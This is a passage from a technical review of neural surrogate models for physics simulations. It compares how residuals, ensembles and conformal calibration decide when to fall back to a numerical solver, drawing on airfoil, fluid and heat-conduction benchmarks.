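Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout*, train a second network to choose between the surrogate and the simulator. Their system, HyPER, needs no residual. The second network, called the policy, looks at the current state and the time and picks which of the two computes the next step. Training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy towards choices that earn a higher reward:

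reward = −(squared error) + (squared error with the same number of random calls) − |share of simulator calls − target share|

The main test was a two-dimensional flow that carries particles, simulated for 20 steps. Srikishan and colleagues used 400 simulations to train the surrogate, another 400 to train the policy and 200 for testing. With a target share of 30 percent, the squared error summed over the run was 0.164. A surrogate of the same design, trained on all 800 simulations and used alone, had a summed error of 0.312.

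Simulator calls at random times achieved most of this gain, with an error of 0.186. For four of the tests, the table compares HyPER with making the same number of calls at random times.

| Test | Error, random calls | Error, HyPER | Runs in which HyPER was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.186 | 0.164 | 57% |
| Weak noise at two times in the run | 0.495 | 0.424 | 61% |
| Strong noise at two times in the run | 2.443 | 1.706 | 73% |
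| Fluid escapes through the top boundary | 0.865 | 0.527 | 80.5% |

Under normal conditions, errors were similar from step to step, so the timing of the solver calls mattered little. Timing mattered more when something disturbed the run, but the boundary always opened at steps 12 to 16, and the noise also came at fixed steps. The policy receives the time as an input and had trained on 400 simulations with the same disturbance, so it could have learned the schedule. The test does not show that it would detect an unexpected change.

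In the boundary test, a surrogate retrained on the new conditions had a lower error than HyPER at the end of the run (0.014 compared with 0.027) but a higher error over the whole run. In a 100-step simulation of underground water flow, HyPER's error per step was 0.27, compared with 4.3 for the better of two surrogates used alone.

HyPER's target share makes its running time predictable, but it calls the simulator in about 30 percent of steps whether the case is easy or hard, so users can't judge from the number of calls whether to trust the result. ANCHOR calls the solver more often when residuals are larger, which makes its running time unpredictable.

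### Correcting every step

Another approach is to correct every state before it becomes the next input. After each network step, *PhysicsCorrect* (Huang and Perdikaris, 2026) applies the Newton step described earlier. This means solving a linear system whose matrix, *J*, is the derivative of the residual with respect to the new state.

Solving this system from scratch at each step would take too long. Huang and Perdikaris therefore evaluate the nonlinear terms at the known old state, so that *J* stays the same throughout the run. The program can then compute the inverse of *J* once, in 8.7 seconds for a 64 × 64 grid, and reuse it. A run of 200 fluid-flow steps took 0.90 seconds with the correction and 0.69 without. That is about 30 percent longer, although the paper's summary gives an overhead below 5 percent.

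For a single step of the flow, the correction reduced the relative error from 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. For all three network designs, the uncorrected networks diverged over 1,000 steps while the corrected ones stayed accurate.

There is a simple algebraic reason why the network's design made little difference. If the residual is linear in the new state, it equals *Jû* − *b*, where *b* depends only on the old state. The corrected prediction is then

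*û* − *J*⁻¹(*Jû* − *b*) = *J*⁻¹*b*

The network's prediction cancels out of the corrected result. Suppose a quantity decays at a rate equal to its own value, with a time step of 0.1 and a current value of 1. The conventional formula (new − 1) / 0.1 = −new gives 0.909. The correction also produces 0.909, whether the network predicts 0.95 or 5. As long as *J* has an inverse, the method is a conventional solver step, apart from rounding. Its results in the fluid and wave tests are therefore evidence about the solver formula and the speed of the stored inverse. A fair test of the network's contribution would run the same formula without the network.

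The remaining error supports this reading. Huang and Perdikaris found that the reference solution leaves a residual in their formula because the solution and the formula use different approximations. When they subtracted this residual before correcting, the error fell to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. This adjustment can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the reference solution in advance.

In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, the corrected state does depend on the network's prediction, because the residual contains the nonlinear terms at the new state and the stored inverse is only approximate. The correction still made 1,000-step runs much more stable, and recomputing *J* every 3 to 10 steps helped little. A simplified residual gave clearly higher errors, so an accurate residual mattered more than an accurate inverse.

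This design has no alarm and no deferral rate. Each corrected state has a residual close to zero, so the residual no longer shows when the run has drifted, as it did in the low-viscosity flow of Jiang and colleagues.

Grid size is another limit, because the stored inverse has one entry for every pair of grid points, or about 17 million for a 64 × 64 grid. A 256 × 256 grid, the size Roy and colleagues used for the Navier–Stokes equations, would need 4.3 billion entries, or 34 gigabytes at double precision.

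## Airflow around wings: ranking predictions by their residual

A steady flow has no time steps, so the network predicts the whole solution at once and errors cannot build up. The warning signal instead ranks many separate predictions so that the solver can recompute the worst ones.

The usual test case is an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. A designer wants the lift and drag of many airfoils at many speeds and angles, which can be calculated from the time-averaged speed and pressure of the surrounding air. AirfRANS, a public benchmark from 2022, contains about 1,000 simulated airfoil flows, each of which took a solver about 25 minutes on 16 processor cores. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) uses it to test whether the residual can identify a network's worst predictions. One of the paper's networks needed about 3.5 seconds per case, including preparing its input.

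### The residual of an averaged flow

Air flowing past a wing is usually turbulent, and its eddies are too small and too quick for a designer to simulate individually. Solvers therefore often use the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe only the average flow. Averaging leaves an extra term for the eddies' effect on the average flow, and the equations contain no formula for it. A turbulence model estimates this term, typically by treating the eddies as extra viscosity, called eddy viscosity. In the AirfRANS test cases, eddy viscosity averages about five times the viscosity of the air.

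A program that computes the residual needs the eddy viscosity too, and has to take it from the network, along with the pressure *p* and the two velocity components *u* and *v*. Jabbary and Ghanavati place all four on a regular grid of 128 × 128 points and evaluate three equations at each point. The first checks that air neither appears nor disappears:

mass residual = ∂*u*/∂*x* + ∂*v*/∂*y*

The second checks the balance of forces along *x*:

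force residual = *u* × ∂*u*/∂*x* + *v* × ∂*u*/∂*y* + ∂*p*/∂*x* − (air viscosity + eddy viscosity) × (∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*²)

The third does the same along *y*. At each point, the program takes the square root of the sum of the three squared residuals, then averages the result over the field to get one score per case.

The result only approximates the residual of the solver's equations. The network's eddy viscosity may be wrong, and the formula omits a term for how that viscosity varies in space. The grid is also much coarser than the solver's mesh. It has 16,384 points, while an AirfRANS solution has between 160,000 and 200,000, so the layer of slowed air along the wing is thinner than one grid cell. This simplification is common. *Deep Learning Methods for Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Simulations of Airfoil Flows* (2018) moved solver output from a mesh fitted to the wing onto a grid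 of the same size, because convolutional networks work on regular grids.

### Rank correlations for three kinds of network

Jabbary and Ghanavati trained a Fourier neural operator, Transolver and MeshGraphNet on 800 AirfRANS cases and tested them on 200. Transolver groups the points of the flow into learned regions and exchanges information between the regions, while MeshGraphNet passes information between neighbouring points. They also trained a Fourier neural operator on DeepCFD, a data set of non-turbulent flows around circles, squares and rhombi, and tested it on the largest bodies, which they had held out of training. The table shows the rank correlation between each case's residual score and its true error, averaged over several training runs.

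| Network | Data set | Training runs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | AirfRANS | 3 | 0.397 |
| Fourier neural operator, no physics penalty in training | AirfRANS | 3 | 0.605 |
| Transolver | AirfRANS | 5 | 0.611 |
| MeshGraphNet | AirfRANS | 3 | 0.851 |
| Fourier neural operator | DeepCFD | 3 | 0.770 |

The correlation was positive in every run, but it does not reliably show which network is best. MeshGraphNet has the highest correlation partly because its errors vary widely from case to case, which makes them easy to rank. The DeepCFD figure is an average over runs that ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. The DeepCFD flows have no eddy viscosity, so the residual formula needs no turbulence model. This may explain why the correlation was stronger than for the same kind of network on AirfRANS.

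The first two rows are relevant to the earlier caution about using the same residual both to improve a prediction and to judge it. The standard Fourier network was trained with a penalty on the residual. Training it without the penalty raised the correlation from 0.397 to 0.605 and reduced the errors in velocity and pressure around the wing, but doubled the squared error in pressure on the wing's surface.

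The residual was much better at ranking cases than at locating errors within a case. Within one flow field, the rank correlation between residual and error was only about 0.2 for single grid cells and about 0.3 for patches of 16 × 16 cells. A program could use the residual to choose which cases to send to the solver, but the residual would be a weak basis for choosing which parts of a flow field to send.

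### Unseen angles of attack

AirfRANS also has two tests on conditions outside the training range. One uses unseen Reynolds numbers, which rise with speed and wing size, and the other uses unseen angles of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The rank correlation between the Fourier network's residual and its error was 0.75 on unseen Reynolds numbers but only 0.31 on unseen angles of attack.

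A learned correction brought it back to 0.75. The corrector is a second network that estimates how far the prediction is from the solver's answer, given the prediction, the residual field and the shape of the wing. It feeds its output back in as input until the estimate settles. It is trained to match the solver's answers, not to shrink the residual.

The correction could strengthen the signal while making some predictions worse. On unseen angles, it lowered the squared error in pressure by 24 percent and in *u* by 18 percent, but raised it by 7 percent in *v*. On familiar conditions, it raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.83, but more than doubled the squared error in *v* and raised the squared error in pressure by 57 percent. For Transolver, which was already far more accurate, the correction lowered all three errors and left the correlation at 0.61.

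Jabbary and Ghanavati tested unseen angles and Reynolds numbers only with the weaker Fourier network, so their results don't show how the residual of an accurate network behaves there. They also applied Transolver to a cylinder, a shape absent from its training data. The predicted flow was visibly wrong because the air did not slow down at the surface. After scaling for wind speed, the residual away from the surface was about seven times as high as for well-predicted airfoils. This test covered only one shape and had no reference solution, so it can't be used to calculate a correlation between residual and error.

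Other kinds of warning signal also weaken at unseen angles. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that estimate their own uncertainty on this AirfRANS task. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from 0.63 to 0.68, depending on the method. With every method, uncertainty grew by a smaller proportion than error. Sun and colleagues found the same problem for gravity waves from storms in a warmer climate. *NeuralFoil* (2025), a fast analysis tool for airfoils, returns a confidence score with each result but computes no residual. In a demonstration on one airfoil, the score flagged conditions beyond stall, the point at which air separates from the wing and lift drops.

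### Rejecting the worst tenth

To test the ranking, Jabbary and Ghanavati trained five Transolvers, averaged their predictions and measured the error of the average on the 200 familiar cases. They counted the 20 cases with the largest errors as bad. The residual identified the bad cases with an AUROC of 0.871, the spread among the five networks with 0.894, and a combination of the two rankings with 0.905. With only 20 bad cases, the standard error of an AUROC of this size is about 0.05, so these differences could be due to chance.

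Rejecting the 20 cases with the highest combined warning signal gave 91 percent of the reduction in average error that a perfect ranking would have given. Ranking by the residual alone gave 67 percent, and random rejection would give no reduction on average.

The absolute gain was small. The average error of the remaining cases fell from 0.40 to 0.35 percent, and even a perfect ranking would have lowered it only to about 0.345 percent. The worst tenth of predictions had an average error of roughly 0.9 percent, so this network had few serious failures to catch on familiar cases.

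If the solver computed the rejected tenth, the average error over all 200 cases would be about 0.32 percent, compared with 0.36 percent for a random tenth. Preparing the input and running five networks takes about 11.5 seconds per case, about 130 times faster than the solver. Sending a tenth of the cases to the solver raises the average time to about 160 seconds and reduces the speed-up to about 9. The timings are only a rough guide because the solver ran on 16 processor cores and the networks on a graphics card. Few designers would accept a 14-fold slowdown to reduce the average error from 0.40 to 0.32 percent.

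Computing the residual and the rest of the check took 1.1 milliseconds, while running the four additional networks took about 8 seconds. Jabbary and Ghanavati conclude that a user can get two thirds of the benefit with almost no extra computation. However, the 67 percent figure comes from the averaged prediction of all five networks, and a user who has run all five can already compute the spread. For single Transolvers with the learned correction, they report an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 for the residual, which supports the same conclusion less directly. Once cases go to the solver, the extra 8 seconds are small compared with the 150 seconds that fallback adds to the average case.

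NeuroForge's code reports which region it would hand over to a solver but does not yet call one. The trigger is the estimated uncertainty, not the residual.

Average error over the flow field is also a poor guide to the error in lift and drag, the quantities a designer wants. Jabbary and Ghanavati computed lift from Transolver's predicted fields with a median error below 4 percent, but the median error in drag was about 2.7 times the drag itself. The same calculation on the solver's own fields gave a median drag error of 23 percent, so most of the drag error came from the network's predictions. They did not test whether the residual ranks cases by their error in drag. It may rank them poorly, because the program sets the residual to zero in the cells next to the wing, where network errors tend to be largest.

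### The residual floor

In the linear problems described earlier, the residual is *Ae*, the matrix times the error. On the AirfRANS grid, even the solver's own answer leaves a residual, because of the missing term and the coarse spacing. Jabbary and Ghanavati call it the residual floor. For a prediction with a small error *e*, the residual is approximately

*r* = *r*\* + *Le*

where *r*\* is the floor and *L* describes how the residual changes with the error. An example with a single number shows the effect. Let *r*\* be 0.2 and *L* be 1.

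| Error of the prediction | Size of the residual |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 |

When the errors are large, the floor hardly matters and the residual ranks the predictions correctly. Near the right answer the ranking is unreliable, because a prediction that is off by 0.2 has a lower residual than the perfect one. Starting from the perfect prediction and lowering the residual would therefore increase the error.

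Jabbary and Ghanavati prove the general version. If the floor is not zero, the solver's answer does not have the lowest possible residual. With the approximation above, the nearest field that does can be as far from the solver's answer as the floor multiplied by a stability constant. In the same theorem, they identify errors for which a small step that lowers the residual makes the error larger.

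Ranking predictions by their residual assumes that the correct flow has the smallest one. In a check on all 200 test cases, the solver's answer always left a residual, averaging 0.192 in size. A uniform wind that blows straight through the wing leaves exactly zero, because every derivative in the equations is zero. Ranking by residual therefore places a flow that ignores the wing above the correct one.

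Adding a penalty for air that moves at the wing's surface did not rule out the uniform wind, although a similar check at the ends worked for the differential equation earlier. With the penalty, the uniform wind scored 0.073 and the solver's answer 0.187. The layer of slowed air is thinner than a grid cell, so even the solver's answer has moving air in the cells along the wing. The uniform wind had the smaller value on both parts of the score, so no weighting of the two could reverse the order.

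Some errors do not change the residual. The equations contain only the gradient of the pressure, so adding the same constant to the predicted pressure everywhere leaves the residual unchanged. The network also predicts four fields while the program checks only three equations, so part of an error in the eddy viscosity can go undetected.

Building the residual from the solver's solution removes the floor, but the residual then can't serve as a warning signal because it can be computed only for cases the solver has already solved. *Synthetic Dataset Generation, Physical Consistency and Active Learning for Shape-Informed Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses such a residual for blood flow. Its network predicts only the velocity at one moment of the heartbeat, so the residual formula takes the pressure and the velocity's rate of change from the solver's solution. This makes the residual exactly zero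 at that solution. The residual is still useful for training, which is how the paper uses it.

### Lowering the residual and refusing to raise it

Jabbary and Ghanavati compared the residual with the error as the learned corrector improved the Fourier network's predictions. The table shows the squared error in *u* and the residual after different numbers of correction rounds.

| Rounds | Squared error in *u* | Residual | Rank correlation of residual and error |
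|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 2.58 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The error fell by about 40 percent in three rounds, but the residual became almost five times larger. Part of this increase is due to the floor, which is the residual of the solver's own answer. In a separate check of a Fourier network, 160 of 200 predictions had a lower residual than the solver's answer, probably because the network smooths the flow. Correcting such a prediction to match the solver's answer raises its residual.

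The floor explains only part of the rise, because the residual went well above 0.192. Fine ripples, which have a large residual for their size, would explain the rest, although Jabbary and Ghanavati did not test this. The table comes from one trained network, whose corrector was not designed to lower the residual. It therefore shows that smaller errors can come with larger residuals, but not that minimising the residual fails.

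The last column rises with the residual, as the formula predicts. The further the residual is above the floor, the more of it comes from the error.

A second corrector is a closer test of whether lowering the residual reduces the error, because its program accepts a correction only if the residual does not rise. If the full step raises the residual, the program halves the step up to four times before rejecting the correction. With the Fourier network, this corrector left the squared error in *u* unchanged at 3.48 and reduced none of the errors around the wing.

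The same acceptance rule gave better results with Transolver and the first corrector. In 600 trials, it accepted the full correction about half the time, accepted a shortened one in nearly all other cases, and rejected the correction entirely once. The accepted corrections lowered the true error in 89 percent of cases, with a median reduction of 5.8 percent.

A corrector trained on solver answers set the direction of these steps, and the gate chose only how far to go. The rule can therefore work with one corrector and achieve nothing with another, and the gate's own contribution is unclear. Without a gate, the full correction lowered Transolver's squared errors by 8 to 25 percent, or about 4 to 13 percent in the errors themselves. The gated steps lowered the errors by amounts within that range, so they may be no more accurate than the ungated ones. The gate guarantees that the residual does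 not rise, but because of the floor, this does not guarantee a smaller error.

The corrector did not need the residual field either. When Jabbary and Ghanavati replaced that input with zeros in training and testing, the corrector did slightly better in all five runs. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' Error-Conditioned Neural Solver stopped improving without the residual field. Jabbary and Ghanavati suggest that residual-based corrections such as PhysicsCorrect work where the true solution leaves almost no residual and fail where it leaves a large one.

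### Three-dimensional flows and NVIDIA's guardrails

All of this evidence comes from two-dimensional flows, and most of it from one benchmark, one grid size and 200 test cases. Jabbary and Ghanavati leave three-dimensional flows to future work because the data sets take up terabytes and often contain flows that change over time.

*A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (Tangsali, Ranade and colleagues, 2025) compares three NVIDIA networks on 484 simulated car shapes. Two of them predict only the pressure and friction on the car's surface, which is enough to compute drag. These two have no residual to check, because evaluating the flow equations requires the velocity of the surrounding air. Tangsali and colleagues also advise caution where a residual is available, since a network trained on simulations with numerical errors usually can't be more consistent with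 the equations than its data.

NVIDIA includes several checks in PhysicsNeMo, its open-source toolkit for physics networks. NVIDIA's *Don’t Yet Trust the Model, Test the Physics* (2026) explains that they are there because a model can have a low mean squared error and still violate physical constraints. NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes checks at three stages.

Before the network runs, a geometry check reduces a three-dimensional shape to 22 numbers, such as the position of its centre, its dimensions and its surface area. The check keeps position, orientation and scale so that a car in the wrong units or facing the wrong way stands out. It fits a probability distribution to these numbers for the training shapes, then ranks how unusual a new shape is compared with them. In NVIDIA's example, a shape more unusual than 99 percent of the training shapes triggers a warning, and one more unusual than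 99.9 percent triggers a rejection. With a training set as small as the 436 cars that Tangsali and colleagues used, a shape is rejected only if it is more unusual than every car in the set.

A second check runs inside the network, and currently only one NVIDIA model, GeoTransolver, supports it. During training, the check builds a min-max box, as in the climate models, from quantities derived from settings such as inlet speed. It also stores the network's internal summary of each training shape. For a new shape, it measures the average distance to the ten nearest stored summaries. The alarm threshold is 1.5 times the 99th percentile of this distance among the training shapes. The check prints a warning and lets the calculation continue, so users who want a fallback have to build it.

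A sample program moves the network's prediction onto a volume mesh and computes the mass and force residuals. NVIDIA notes that high residuals in the wake or in regions of strong shear often indicate an unreliable prediction. Another sample program measures the spread among predictions from several saved versions of a network, or among predictions for differently meshed copies of the same shape.

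NVIDIA labels the guardrails experimental and warns that they may change without notice, and *Guardrails* gives no figures on how often a flagged prediction is wrong. NVIDIA's advice on the residual is consistent with the floor theorem. *Uncertainty Quantification* says that a high residual is a reason to suspect a prediction but a low one does not prove it right, and that residuals in the training data weaken the signal further. It also warns that the spread among several networks' predictions can stay narrow on an input unlike anything in their training data, so a user who relies on the spread should first test it on unfamiliar cases with known answers.

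## Setting the threshold by conformal calibration of residuals

The fallback rules described so far set their thresholds using trial runs, as in the climate models, or a formula that depends on the units of the field, as in ANCHOR. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from held-out cases, so that a chosen share of new, similar cases falls below it. The method works for any network, grid and choice of units, but its guarantee depends on which quantity the program measures on the held-out cases.

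### How split conformal calibration works

In the split version, the developer sets aside cases that the network did not train on. The program gives each case a score, such as the size of its residual or its true error, and sorts the scores. With 99 scores and a miss rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. In general, it is the *k*th smallest of *n* scores, where *k* is (1 − miss rate) × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

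If a new case is of the same kind as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined set. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 91st to 100th, counting from the lowest, which has a probability of 10 percent. This holds whatever the network's accuracy or the distribution of the scores.

Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but designs that an optimiser has picked and the later states of a simulation that runs on its own output usually do not.

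The number of held-out cases limits how small the miss rate can be. With eight cases and a miss rate of 10 percent, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so it is set to infinity. A miss rate of 1 percent needs at least 99 cases for a finite threshold.

The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets that the developer might have drawn. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, give the distribution of the true share of new cases below the threshold when it is set from a single held-out set. The standard deviation of this share around 90 percent is 3 percentage points with 99 scores and about 1 point with 999.

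Papers on conformal methods call the share of new cases within the threshold or range "coverage". Because that word has another meaning in selective prediction, this report uses the term "containment rate" instead.

Calibration picks one point on the risk-coverage curve. It does not change how the signal ranks the cases, so a signal with an AUROC of 0.6 before calibration still has an AUROC of 0.6 afterwards.

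### Calibrating on the residual

Calibration normally requires a solver run for every held-out case to get the true answer. Gopakumar and colleagues avoid this by using the residual as the score, since it can be computed without knowing the solution. They run the network on new inputs, compute the residuals and set the threshold from them.

The program computes the residual with finite differences, which estimate derivatives from neighbouring grid values. To estimate the sum of the second derivatives in two dimensions, it adds a cell's four neighbours, subtracts four times the cell's own value and divides by the square of the grid spacing. Applying this pattern across the whole field is a convolution, which machine learning libraries compute very quickly. In the team's test, the convolution was 1,000 times faster than an ordinary implementation on a standard processor.

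The per-cell version, one of the method's two versions, calibrates a separate threshold for each point in space and time, so it shows where in a field the residual is unusually large. It is a poor basis for rejecting whole predictions because, at a miss rate of 10 percent, a tenth of the cells in a field exceed their thresholds on average.

The whole-field version divides the residual in each cell by the standard deviation of the held-out residuals in that cell, and takes the largest result as the prediction's score. A new prediction passes only if its residual stays within the band in every cell. For the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, this band was 50 times wider than the per-cell one. Gopakumar and colleagues propose rejecting predictions whose residuals leave the band, solving those cases numerically and adding the solutions to the training data.

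They tested the method on the one-dimensional advection and Burgers' equations, and on the two-dimensional wave equation, Navier–Stokes equations and magnetohydrodynamics (the flow of an electrically conducting fluid). The table compares three methods on the two-dimensional problems, with a target of 95 percent. The time includes the predictions, the calibration and any solver runs needed for calibration.

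| Equation | Method | Containment, familiar conditions | Containment, new conditions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | Conformal, residual | 95.5% | 95.4% | 32 |
| Wave | Conformal, true error | 95.7% | 95.6% | 2,022 |
| Wave | Ensemble spread | 98.0% | 83.4% | 112 |
| Navier–Stokes | Conformal, residual | 95.4% | 95.6% | 134 |
| Navier–Stokes | Conformal, true error | 95.6% | 95.5% | 20,026 |
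| Navier–Stokes | Ensemble spread | 91.3% | 30.7% | 147 |
| Magnetohydrodynamics | Conformal, residual | 95.5% | 95.7% | 482 |
| Magnetohydrodynamics | Conformal, true error | 95.6% | 95.6% | 40,042 |
| Magnetohydrodynamics | Ensemble spread | 78.2% | 39.6% | 235 |

Calibrating on the residual was 60 to 150 times faster than calibrating on the true error, but it could still take much longer than running the network. For magnetohydrodynamics, the network made its predictions in 40 seconds, and prediction with calibration took twelve times as long.

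In the table, the containment rate for the ensemble and the true-error method is the share of true values inside the predicted range, but for the residual method it is the share of residuals inside the residual band. The network's mean squared error on the wave equation was about 140 times larger under the new conditions, yet the residual method's containment rate hardly changed.

### What the residual guarantee covers

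Gopakumar and colleagues prove that the residual of a new prediction lies within the threshold with at least the chosen probability if the residuals of the held-out and new predictions are exchangeable. This guarantee does not involve the true solution.

This implies little about accuracy, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a network for the wave equation returns a field of zeros for every input. This field satisfies the equation exactly, so every residual is zero, the threshold is zero and every prediction passes. Gopakumar and colleagues can also calibrate a band for the boundary conditions, but zeros satisfy those too. The predictions violate only the initial condition, which their check omits because it is an input to the network.

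The guarantee also fixes the deferral rate. With a whole-field miss rate of 10 percent, about 10 percent of familiar cases go to the solver, whether the network's typical error is 0.1 percent or 50 percent. A poor network has a wider band, so users also have to look at the width and decide what residual they can accept.

The calibration adapts to the grid. A coarse grid inflates every residual, including the held-out ones, so the threshold rises with them. On a one-dimensional problem, the containment rate stayed on target with time steps of 0.01 and 0.005, and the band was wider for the longer step. A threshold from one grid is useless on another, so recalibrating requires running the network again on each grid.

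Two further tests came from nuclear fusion. In one, a neural operator predicted how blobs of hot plasma move in a reactor, about a million times faster than the numerical code. A map of the residual for the temperature equation resembled the map of the true error. The other test used the band to discard physically inconsistent predictions of the magnetic field that holds the plasma in place. Both tests only illustrate single cases. The comparison in the table does not measure whether rejected predictions had larger errors than accepted ones, and a fallback rule needs that information.

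### From a residual bound to an error bound

A user can turn the residual guarantee into an error guarantee if the equation's stability constant is known. For the heated bar with exact values at both ends, the largest error is at most one eighth of the largest residual. If calibration puts the threshold for the largest residual at 0.4, at least 90 percent of new predictions have an error of at most 0.05. This holds only if the residual also stays below 0.4 between the grid points, which a finite-difference check does not test.

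The step is harder when that constant is unknown. Gopakumar and colleagues explain that the general step requires carrying the whole set of allowed residuals back through an integral, using approximations or computationally intensive random sampling, and they leave it unsolved. Jabbary and Ghanavati argue that the residual floor and errors that do not appear in the residual are concrete obstacles to it. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) also concludes that residuals show local violations of an equation but do not give a statistical bound on the error.

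The Newton correction of Singh and colleagues needs no conformal step, because it bounds the error with constants that they derive from the equation before looking at the trained network. The bound holds for predictions close enough to the solution.

### Calibrating on the true error

When the held-out cases have solver answers, the program can calibrate on the error itself. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) does this for steady heat conduction on a 32 × 32 grid, with 800 solver runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. The next table shows how often the range around each predicted temperature contained the true one; the target was 90 percent. The dropout and ensemble ranges extend two standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

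| Method | Containment | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 52.4% | 10.5 ms |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 77.2% | 105 ms |
| Conformal, constant width | 88.9% | 2.1 ms |
| Conformal, width scaled by dropout | 89.1% | 107 ms |

Both conformal methods fell about a percentage point short of the target, which is within normal sampling variation for 200 calibration cases. Scaling the width took 50 times as long and left the average width unchanged at 0.019.

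A range of constant width cannot be a warning signal on its own because it is the same for every case. Tan and colleagues could use one as a trigger only because their users had a limit to compare it with. A scaled range can serve as a signal because its width varies from case to case. To build one, the program divides each held-out error by the case's warning signal and calibrates the ratio. If the threshold for the ratio is 3, a new case with a signal of 0.02 has an error of at most 0.06 with 90 percent probability. The user can then send every case whose error bound exceeds a tolerance, say 0.05, to the solver.

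However, the 90 percent applies to all cases together, not to the ones the program keeps. If the program keeps 50 of 100 cases and the ranges miss the truth in 10 of the 100, all 10 misses could be among the 50 it kept, for a miss rate of 20 percent. A user who cares about the accepted predictions should measure their miss rate separately.

The residual can also do the scaling. In Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, the score is

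score = true error / (1 + *λ* × size of the residual)

where *λ* sets how strongly the residual widens the range. The containment rate was between 89 and 91 percent in six test problems on heat, structures and fluids. Because the method calibrates on true errors, it keeps its guarantee even when the residual is a bad guide. The residual only decides which parts of the field get the wider ranges, and Chin notes that the advantage disappears if residual and error are uncorrelated. The gain may be small for flows like those of Jabbary and Ghanavati, where the residual was poor at locating errors within a field.

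In the heat conduction tests, Chin pooled the errors of all grid cells from all 200 calibration cases, so the guarantee holds only on average across cells. Nine fields could lie entirely inside their ranges and a tenth entirely outside, and the containment rate would still be 90 percent. A user therefore can't tell from this rate which fields to send to the solver.

Stent and Boullé solve this by giving each field a single score. A second network predicts the error at every point, and the score is the factor that scales this prediction so that the range contains the truth at 90 percent of the points. After calibration, at least 90 percent of new fields have at least 90 percent of their points in range. They tested this on flow through porous material, with 500 calibration and 1,000 test cases, and repeated the split 3,000 times. The containment rates matched the predicted distribution. An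 earlier method by Ma and colleagues, which adds a safety margin, contained about 98 percent of fields at a 60 × 60 resolution, and its ranges were 1.16 to 2.37 times as wide, depending on the grid.

On a turbulent flow, the network had a relative error of about 13 percent. The guarantee still held, but the ranges were wide. This is the right behaviour for a fallback rule, because a wide range shows the user that the prediction is poor, in the same units as the prediction.

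The drawback is the solver time. At 25 minutes per case, as for the airfoils in the previous section, 200 calibration runs would take about 83 hours on 16 processor cores. The user has to do these runs once for each network, and again whenever the conditions change.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

The guarantee fails when the new cases are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. The containment rate can then fall below its target by up to the distance between the two joint distributions of inputs and answers, measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Chin first published a version of this theorem that compared only the inputs, then withdrew it after counterexamples showed that two situations can have the same inputs and very different answers.

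Chin also measured the loss in a chain of three networks, in which an electromagnetic model feeds a thermal model, which feeds a structural one. Each network's range was correct for true inputs, but when the networks received each other's predictions instead, the containment rate of the later stages fell by 58 percentage points. Random disturbances of the same size reduced it much less, so testing the networks with artificial noise would have underestimated the loss.

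A time-stepping simulation is also a chain of this kind. Chin cites a proof by Stiller and colleagues (2026) that the distributions of a solution at two nearby times may not overlap at all. In that case, calibration at one time gives no guarantee at the other.

Changing the grid can be just as damaging. When Stent and Boullé calibrated on a coarse grid and ran the network directly on a finer one, no field fell entirely within the prediction bands at any calibration resolution. Lawal and colleagues' results on engineering data fit the same pattern.

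One remedy is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019. It weights the held-out cases to match the mixture of new cases. Suppose that 90 of the 99 held-out cases are mild and 9 are hot, that the hot ones have the nine largest scores, and that half of the new cases will be hot. The usual threshold for a 10 percent miss rate is the largest mild score. Nearly every new hot case exceeds it, so the actual miss rate is about 50 percent. Weighting counts each hot case ten times as heavily as a mild one, which raises the threshold for a new hot case to the largest of the 99 scores.

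Computing the weights requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. Weighting also requires some overlap between the held-out cases and the new inputs, so it could not help if none of the held-out cases were hot. For the same reason, it cannot help with inputs unlike anything in the data.

Another remedy adjusts the threshold during use. In the adaptive method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, the program updates its working miss rate after each case:

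new rate = old rate + step × (target rate − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the last case fell outside its range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10 percent and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the ranges, and a hit raises it by 0.1. Over the long run, about 10 percent of cases are misses even if conditions drift. But the program needs the true answer after each case. A weather forecaster gets it from the next day's measurements, while the user of a surrogate gets it only by running the solver. Neither of Chin's papers tests these remedies, though one names the adaptive method as a possible answer to shift and the other calls weighting a promising direction.

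The residual method has a simpler remedy, because recalibrating it on the new conditions requires no solver runs. Gopakumar and colleagues calibrate and validate on the same range of conditions, which explains why their containment rates stayed near 95 percent in the new conditions. But recalibration hides the change in conditions. On the wave equation, the typical error grew about twelvefold while the share of residuals outside the band stayed near 5 percent, so a fallback rule with a recalibrated threshold would have accepted about as many predictions as before.

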